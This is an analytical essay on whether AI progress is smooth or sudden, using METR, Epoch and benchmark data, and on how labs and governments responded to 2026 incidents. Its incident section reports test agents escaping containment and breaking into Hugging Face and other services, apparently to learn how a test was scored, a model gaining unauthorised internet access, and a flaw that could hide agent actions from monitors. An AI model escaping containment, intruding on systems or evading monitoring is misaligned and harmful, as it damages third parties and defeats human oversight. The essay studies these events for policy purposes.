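In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. When a model can do nearly everything in the set, the result depends on a handful of the longest tasks, so models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours could get similar measurements.

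The time horizon data are therefore moderate evidence for Christiano's view up to early 2026, since a jump equal to many years of progress would have been visible and none appeared. They are little evidence about anything later. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a long time horizon as a trigger, because the chart becomes unreliable at about the point where such a trigger might apply.

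### Longer tasks and everyday work

METR has since tried to extend the range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also write in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer than the old ones and sometimes more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

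A likely reason is that developers improve models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits mathematics and programming but not choosing a promising research direction.

The result fits both views. Weak judgement could hold AI back for years, as people who expect gradual progress tend to think. It could also be the kind of missing ability that, on Yudkowsky's view, might arrive abruptly and make an AI's other abilities far more powerful. The test can't show which view is right, because a count of zero useful designs gives no trend to extrapolate.

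METR's older tasks were also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and answers that a program could mark. A two-hour task is one that would take a skilled newcomer two hours, though an experienced colleague might do it much faster. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

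Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and staff choose which tasks to give AI, so the figures may partly reflect their habits. Even so, this is a good reason to doubt that AI with a month-long horizon on METR's chart could do a month of somebody's job. This is evidence about speed, and a slow rise in useful work could still precede a jump.

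### The largest step on the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to finding jumps because it combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

The largest step since GPT-4 came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. AI Impacts' method converts the step into years. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 from 20 June 2024, which makes the earlier rate about 3.3 points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 135.9, or 5.9 points above the record. So

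years ahead of trend = 5.9 ÷ 3.3 − 0.23 ≈ 1.6

where 0.23 is the twelve weeks in years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as moderate only from ten years, so the largest step on the index falls far short.

Other reasonable choices lead to the same conclusion. The smaller o1-mini scored slightly higher than o1-preview, which makes the step about 1.8 years. The full o1 model added another 6.2 points in December, and treating all three releases as one jump gives about 3.4 years. The earlier rate is also uncertain, partly because no model beat GPT-4 for nearly a year. Using a longer series that starts in December 2021, Epoch AI found a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. At that rate, o1-preview was half a year ahead.

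However, this test was easy to pass. To be ten years ahead of trend in September 2024, a model would have needed a score of about 164, which no model scored by Epoch AI had reached by mid-August 2026. The index therefore rules out a single-day leap over what turned out to be two years of progress, but not smaller leaps that would matter a great deal to a government. A step worth 1.6 years of progress is longer than some of the warning periods people hope to rely on.

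### How much of the change was slope

Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to those with it. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. On the day o1-preview appeared, the non-reasoning line was at 132.6 and the reasoning line at 137.3. This 4.7-point jump in level equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

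If the slower line had continued to September 2026, it would have reached about 145, while the faster one reached nearly 166. The original jump accounts for less than a quarter of that 20-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. Even the jump is uncertain, because in September 2024 the range of scores Epoch would have expected for the next model on one line overlapped with the range for the other.

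The date and cause of the change are less clear. Using the longer series, Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 and finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons that October. If April is right, the index sped up five months before anyone could use a reasoning model, so reasoning can't be the whole cause. Progress on one of Epoch's measures, WeirdML V2, didn't speed up. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training methods haven't focused on such conditions. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

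Since then the faster line has predicted well. Epoch fitted it to data from 1 September 2026. For a record-setting model released two days later, the line gave a score of 165, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch scored the model at 167. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data, more recently put the frontier at 174. Its scale may not match Epoch's, because it scores GPT-4 about four points lower. If the scales do match, 174 is near the top of the line's range for late November.

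The public record thus shows one change of slope, in 2024. The recent doubling of Anthropic's pace would be a second, but the speedup is smaller when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

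Christiano would have expected progress to speed up as much more money and AI labour went into it, and Yudkowsky's view is also consistent with that, so the change in slope hardly helps to decide between them. The faster pace matters more for halting than the small jump that came with it, because it more than halved the time taken to rise from any score to a higher one.

### Why percentages exaggerate suddenness

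Scores on some benchmarks have risen from near zero to near 100% within months. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the research-level mathematics problems in Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, after which Epoch declared the benchmark saturated.

A percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so steady improvement produces an S-shaped curve. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, don't flatten out. On Tier 4 they rose about 770-fold in fourteen months, from about 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1. If they had grown by the same 61% every month, the score would have been 18% after three months, 48% after six and 79% after nine. Anyone who looked only at the first and last scores would see a leap, even if the ability had grown at a constant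 rate.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can all solve, has enough dated scores to try this on real results. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. In percentage points, this looks like a sharp acceleration, from about 7 a month to 24. If one treats the scores as chances of success, however, the odds grew at a roughly constant rate, tripling every month until July and then growing about 2.7-fold a month.

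Newly written benchmarks also make progress look more sudden. Their designers choose problems that current models can't do, so scores start near zero and then go through the steepest part of the curve. Correcting a benchmark can also make scores jump, because a model gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose official answer is wrong. In June 2026, Epoch fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced Tier 4's 50 problems with a corrected set of 43.

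One ARC-AGI-3 result does resemble a real jump. On the same day, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The odds of success rose about 600-fold, more than in the previous six months, though the exact multiple means little because odds are very sensitive near 100%. The result still supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that one missing piece can make a system far more capable, at least on a single kind of task. It also means that a model could test safely below a trigger and exceed it the same day with better software.

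Neither benchmark provides much evidence for one view over the other. Tier 4's scores would look nearly the same whether mathematical ability had climbed steadily or jumped in one release partway through. We would need dated scores from the months between to tell which happened.

### Jumps in a single skill

An index can have the opposite problem and hide a jump. In a simple average of 50 benchmarks, if a model's score rises from 5% to 95% on one and stays the same on the others, the average rises by 1.8 points. Epoch uses a more complex calculation, but any measure that combines dozens of skills will dilute a jump in one.

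This may have happened with hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of the computer security tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute reported results above its earlier trend. Progress on the Epoch index stayed close to its trend line over the same period. Epoch's table lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so the index leaves out one of the models most likely to show a jump.

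Records of software flaws support the same conclusion. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find such flaws on its own, and selected partners were already using it to do so. In June, twenty-one notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that was more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release.

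The number of disclosures could jump without a similar jump in skill. Old software contains years' worth of undiscovered flaws, and the first tool able to search it cheaply will find many at once. Organisations may also have held back their findings until they had repairs ready, then published them together. But a threshold effect would look much like this. A slight fall in the cost of finding a flaw with AI can lead everybody to start looking if it brings the cost below what the finding is worth.

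Yudkowsky's view makes such an episode more likely than Christiano's does, so the cyber results are some evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger if earlier models had been useless at the task, but the disclosure figures can't show whether they were. A trigger based on an index could miss the one skill that makes a model dangerous, so governments should test such skills separately.

### How long each model leads

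GPT-4 held the top of the Epoch index for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the chart can be read in two ways.

These changes of leader may mean that many strong competitors are improving in small steps, as Christiano predicted for an industry that has already found the easy gains. They may also mean that the frontier is moving too fast for any model to stay ahead for long. Both could be true. Some of the changes may not be real, because Epoch AI counts any model with a higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro scores slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 in that edition of the index, but lower in the later edition.

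Of the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 in Epoch's later edition, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. In seven of the twelve changes of leader, the new leader came from the same company as the old one. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it led the best model from any other company by nearly six points, or about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5 overtook it seven weeks later.

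This is fairly good evidence that no project has yet pulled years ahead, at least among released models. But companies also have unreleased models. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three, whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A short lead today also doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's "weird powerful prototype", since he expected it to appear alongside a crowded market of ordinary products.

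### World output and AI revenue

Christiano's test has no result yet, because it depends on the order of a four-year doubling and a one-year doubling of world output, and neither has begun. Output is still growing by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the end, and so far it has. But Christiano's view predicts the same for now, because AI companies are tiny compared with the world economy. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Neither figure is certain, but together they come to about 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

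Suppose that revenue tripled every year and that all of it were new output. This overstates the effect, since some of it replaces other spending. It would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.7 in the second, 2 in the third and 18 in the fifth. Economists might not notice anything odd until the third year. Output figures therefore can't distinguish between the two views today, and they would be a poor trigger for a halt even if Christiano is right.

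Revenue itself is a better test of the two views. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would earn a great deal before the dangerous system appeared, while Christiano expected large and growing profits first. OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled in a year, from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. This growth is in the direction Christiano expected, though faster than the yearly doubling he forecast for OpenAI's Codex alone.

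Investment has also grown over several years, as Christiano expected, without the sudden leap that he said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before. The investment record favours Christiano fairly strongly, though Yudkowsky never treated the question as central.

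### A smooth record and a later threshold

Nearly all these measures compare AI with human work. METR has to time people doing its tasks, and puzzles that every person can solve can't show how much more a system can do once it solves them all. The measures work best while AI is weaker than the people who set the tests. Yudkowsky worries most about a threshold above that range, at which an AI becomes able to defeat or deceive everyone guarding it.

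Some invented probabilities show how little a smooth record can contribute. Suppose someone began in 2020 by giving equal weight to two hypotheses. On the first, AI progress has no dangerous threshold, and the chance of a record as smooth as the actual one is 90%. On the second, a threshold lies somewhere above human ability. That hypothesis hardly constrains what happens lower down, so the chance of the same record might be 70%. After seeing the record, this person should give the second hypothesis a probability of

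0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 44%

which is barely below the 50% they started with. If the second hypothesis had been that AI jumps at every stage of its development, with only a 10% chance of so smooth a record, its probability would have fallen to 10%.

The measurements are therefore evidence against frequent large jumps, but they only slightly reduce the likelihood of a single later one. People could have foreseen the jump in transatlantic crossing speed that came with the first non-stop flight if they had plotted aeroplanes' range as well as their speed. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to measure the particular abilities an AI needs to escape control, such as hiding its intentions from monitors or copying itself to other computers, while it still fails at them.

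## Warning signs so far and how companies and governments responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into other organisations' computers. The intrusion was a warning, alarming but far short of a catastrophe. The case for waiting depends on weaker AI systems visibly misbehaving like this before any system is strong enough to take over, and on whoever has the power to order a halt then using it. By early December, companies and governments had had almost five months to act on the warning.

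Warning shots do come, though some people used to doubt they would, and it is still unclear whether anyone will act on them. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum essay, says that early arguments about AI safety often had AI going quickly from seeming fine to defeating us. That looks less likely now because AI abilities have turned out to be so uneven. A model can hack well enough to do harm while it is still far too weak at other things to take over.

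### Soares's argument from the pandemic

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, expected very little action. He treated the Covid pandemic as a rehearsal for AI, and in early 2021 he had urged people worried about both dangers to press governments on biological risk. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If the world could not agree on a ban after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions, he argued, it would not manage the much harder case of AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it and a more abstract danger. Public money often paid for the gain-of-function laboratories, and by his account only half a dozen scientists, who found the research interesting, were pushing for it. By 2022 there was still no ban, and the US government was still funding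 the work.

He considered two replies. The first was that AI needs only modest help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. The second was that sensible advisers would be more senior by the next disaster. He had some sympathy with this, but asked why they would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

Readers of Soares's essay objected that one failure proves little, since governments had acted on the attacks of 11 September, the Year 2000 computer bug and the Soviet Union's leftover nuclear weapons, and track asteroids without having waited for a disaster. One commenter thought a government could be hopeless at one problem and competent at a harder one, and suggested perhaps a 10% chance of sane behaviour on AI. Another imagined that the leading laboratories might slow down after a warning shot without any change in government policy. A third had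 set up a prediction market, which stood at 7%, on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

The US government has since acted on gain-of-function research, Soares's test case. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* reports a July executive order against funding such research. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began and falls well short of a global ban, so it supports Soares's argument more than it weakens it.

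He and Yudkowsky have not become more hopeful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, they call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would suddenly make the world respond sensibly. They expect a reaction that is minimal, unserious or counterproductive. For instance, a frightening display of AI's abilities might convince a government that it must have the technology first. They still want people to prepare now, to be ready to use a warning shot if one comes.

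### The July intrusion and other disclosures

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name the other four. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

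Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training on 20 September, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

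According to the forum essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, people have to notice and feel a warning shot for it to be effective, and it has to be sudden, unexpected and early enough for a response to work. By those standards, the July intrusion was middling. It was sudden, but the public learned the details over six weeks, nobody died, and people are used to data breaches. Some of the news coverage was also garbled. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the agent as part of "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", which makes a break-in sound like an experiment that went wrong. Nobody knows whether the intrusion came early enough, because that depends on how far off superintelligence is.

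### What the companies stopped

The first public response came from employees. On 28 July, 1,134 people at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number later passed 1,300. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and also read it as preparation for slowing down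 later.

The signatures look much like what the 7% prediction market was about, although the signatories worried mainly about automated AI research under intense competition. Competition also explains why they turned to Washington. According to the summary of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry was coming to agree that it might soon need to slow down, but no laboratory could risk doing so alone.

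OpenAI briefly slowed its work on its own. Right after the intrusion, it stopped running its frontier models in research settings where they could execute code or reach the internet. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI later said that it restarted the run on 28 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued throughout. Monitoring, one of the new safeguards, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reports a shift of resources towards safety.

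The intrusion was only part of the reason. OpenAI also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, which was still unreleased, might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. The company stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after the largest run restarted.

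Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted cyber tests by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that he had come to think over the previous few months that investing in preventing risks was not enough. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because AI was helping to build it, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents might do. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

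The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Dario Amodei's plan. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

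Eight days after the essay, OpenAI's research model reached the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways out, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI fixed them. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause was the broadest that any company announced in 2026. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, although the model had already been trained.

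### What governments did

The US government had used binding powers before the intrusion. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, which Miotti cites as proof that governments can act quickly. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop companies from training new ones.

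After July the government was less forceful. In mid-September, some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* found little progress. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. China's state-run Global Times also objected, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly. That reaction is understandable, since Amodei had paired the slowdown with tighter limits on chip sales to China.

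On 23 September, Senator Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the House version. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments were due to talk again by November.

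On 28 September several heads of state published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage the risks alone. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) urged countries to go further by pressing companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and investing in technology for verifying a future agreement between the United States and China.

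Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the next day. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but none of these promises can be enforced in court.

### Congress after the midterm elections

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one of these initiatives that would stop training. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports its introduction, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes its terms. The bill combines an early halt with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that uses 10²⁵ or more operations in training until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. That limit is ten times the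 one in MIRI's draft agreement, so a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would remain legal. Some people who recklessly broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Neither version has left committee, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. The sponsors could then reintroduce them in a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Within days of the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban to come on the new majority's first day.

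She and Sanders repeated the demand late in the month, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams reports that Wang was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's still unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Will Fithian, the statistician who re-analysed METR's time horizons, pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta or asked the government to do it. Fithian's own proposal was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China.

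Support for a pause in Congress is well short of what it would take to override a presidential veto, which is 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for a pause, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an override would be pretty hard at today's level of concern, although 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly.

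He sees better chances for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. He also suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their model weights before training anything more powerful, which comes close to a conditional pause. This could win support because many members of both parties dislike the idea of China stealing American weights. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is more cautious about timing, because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

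As of 1 December, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI bill, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen members of both parties had joined a new caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them.

Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But a legal speed limit would go further than anything the companies have accepted so far.

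### Quick reactions that stopped little

The table counts days from 13 July, when the intrusion ended. Timing alone can't show that the intrusion caused each response. Amodei was also worried about the pace of progress, and OpenAI's second pause followed a new incident on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after 13 July | Binding? | Did it stop training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
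| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* | 15 | No | No |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI's first pause | 36 | No | Some, for two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| 31 August (announced) | Anthropic's pause | 49 | No | Some, for several weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | 61 | No | No |
| 20 September | OpenAI's second pause | 69 | No | Yes, for its most capable models, for 11 days |
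| 23 September | Sanders–Casar bill | 72 | Only if it becomes law | No |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue | 74 | No | No |
| 28 September | Heads of state's joint statement | 77 | No | No |
| 29 September | White House accord | 78 | No | No |
| November | Calls in Congress for a pause and a ban | About 16 to 20 weeks | No | No |

One can read this as a success. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity's response to earlier warning signs as closer to no response than to a bad one, but that description no longer fits. Within eleven weeks of an incident that killed nobody, two leading companies had paused training, their chief executives had called for a slower pace, and the two most powerful governments had agreed to talk about it. By comparison, governments took 28 months to sign a treaty after the ozone hole was reported.

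Every pause was voluntary and temporary, and no government stopped a training run. If capability doubles every four months, OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses together delayed progress by at most about a fifth of a doubling period. At that rate, capability would have grown about 1.6-fold in the 78 days before the accord. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

The second reading is the better guide to whether governments would halt in time. Events also fit Soares's view better than it first seems, since one of his defenders explained in 2022 that Soares put more hope in companies than in governments, and it is companies that have stopped things. The reader who expected laboratories to slow down without a change of policy was right about the direction, but hoped this might gain a couple of years, and so far it has gained weeks.

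Five months is a short trial, though. Another of Soares's readers noted that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a significant law. By that standard, a bill within eleven weeks and a new majority that is thinking about AI are promising. But a law that takes six to ten years would come too late if the warning period is only a year or two. A worse incident might speed up legislation, but relying on one means hoping for harm that is severe enough to frighten governments but still survivable.

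### What the incidents reveal about the danger

The July intrusion is good evidence that AI agents can hack real companies and that OpenAI's containment was poor. It is weak evidence about the many other abilities that superintelligence would need, so even a government willing to act on the intrusion would not have learned from it how much time was left before superintelligence.

The number of incidents is no better a measure. If one test run in 10,000 ends in an escape, a company that does 10,000 runs a month will have about one escape a month, and a company that does 100,000 with the same model will have about ten. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 organisations came from a broad review of past activity, so it also depends on how hard OpenAI looked. Better containment could reduce the number to zero while the models became more dangerous. A trigger based on incidents would therefore depend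 on the care companies take at least as much as on the capability of their AI.

The incidents bear on the hope that people will learn from weaker systems before the first critical try. The July agents misbehaved long before they could have taken over anything, which is the favourable case for Shlegeris, and OpenAI learned from them. It tightened its isolation and monitoring, later used agents to attack its own defences, and fixed what they found. But another model got out on 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI had announced the first of these measures and while it was still putting some of them in place. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither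 METR nor Redwood has verified the fixes.

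## Who has changed their mind, and about what

Six years of measurements and incidents have given people on every side reasons to reconsider. They might change their minds about whether AI capability jumps or climbs gradually, how fast it progresses, or which policy they favour, without necessarily changing their minds about the others. Someone who used to expect a jump might now expect a smooth climb lasting eighteen months and still want to halt AI development this year.

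### Yudkowsky and the village idiot

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a chart of intelligence that put the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. Many readers took it to mean that AI would pass from one level to the other very quickly. That year he also forecast a sudden rise in AI capability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

In 2025, when someone posted that the chart had been completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He later confirmed that he meant the time AI would take to go from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He added that the gap had taken up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1. By that dating, AI won gold at the mathematics olympiad ten to fourteen months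 after reaching that level. Even that is much longer than weeks or hours, and winning olympiad gold does not put AI at Einstein's level.

A former MIRI employee recalled that he had originally understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. He thought many predictions from MIRI's circle made sense only on that reading. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders answer that language models got near human level by imitating human writing, which would explain why they then slowed down, and that a different kind of AI could still cross the gap quickly. That may be right, but the forecast is then about systems nobody has built, so the record of existing models is no longer evidence for or against it.

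Yudkowsky had also made a partial concession about the shape of AI progress. In a 2021 conversation, the researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether GPT-3's abilities favoured Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called them some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which he thought was close to Christiano's. He was sceptical of neural networks for years, and Collier credits him with admitting this was a mistake.

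### MIRI's turn from research to a halt

Yudkowsky's policy became stricter despite these concessions, as he and MIRI moved from technical alignment research to campaigning for an international halt. MIRI gave two reasons for the change in January 2024. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough, and that the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss extinction. The first reason depends partly on how fast AI capability grows, but neither depends on whether it will jump.

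Soares's statements fit this explanation. He now asks governments for a halt, though he has no more faith in how they respond to warnings than he had in 2022. His confidence in the alternatives seems to have fallen.

MIRI's argument has changed more visibly than its forecasts. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that they used to argue from a fairly sudden takeoff and have now tried to adopt a broader framework, closer to that of mainstream AI researchers. The reviewer thinks they still sound as if they were reasoning within the old one. Max Harms partly confirms the change in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He and Yudkowsky both still consider an intelligence explosion at least somewhat likely, but Harms says the book helped him see that the core argument doesn't need one.

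### The olympiad forecasts

The 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano changed their audience's views more than their own. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered the chance they gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. In a small survey of readers, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky).

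The two men looked for a claim to bet on that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too would risk being badly wrong. They found no clear disagreement of that kind that would be resolved before the end of the world, so they chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Silver and bronze medals did not count for the bet, and he thought them much more likely than gold.

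At first he thought gold was well over five years away. He raised his estimate within the week after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, though he had seen no new progress in AI. His main worry was that a conventional theorem-proving program might get an unusually convenient set of problems. He thought a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

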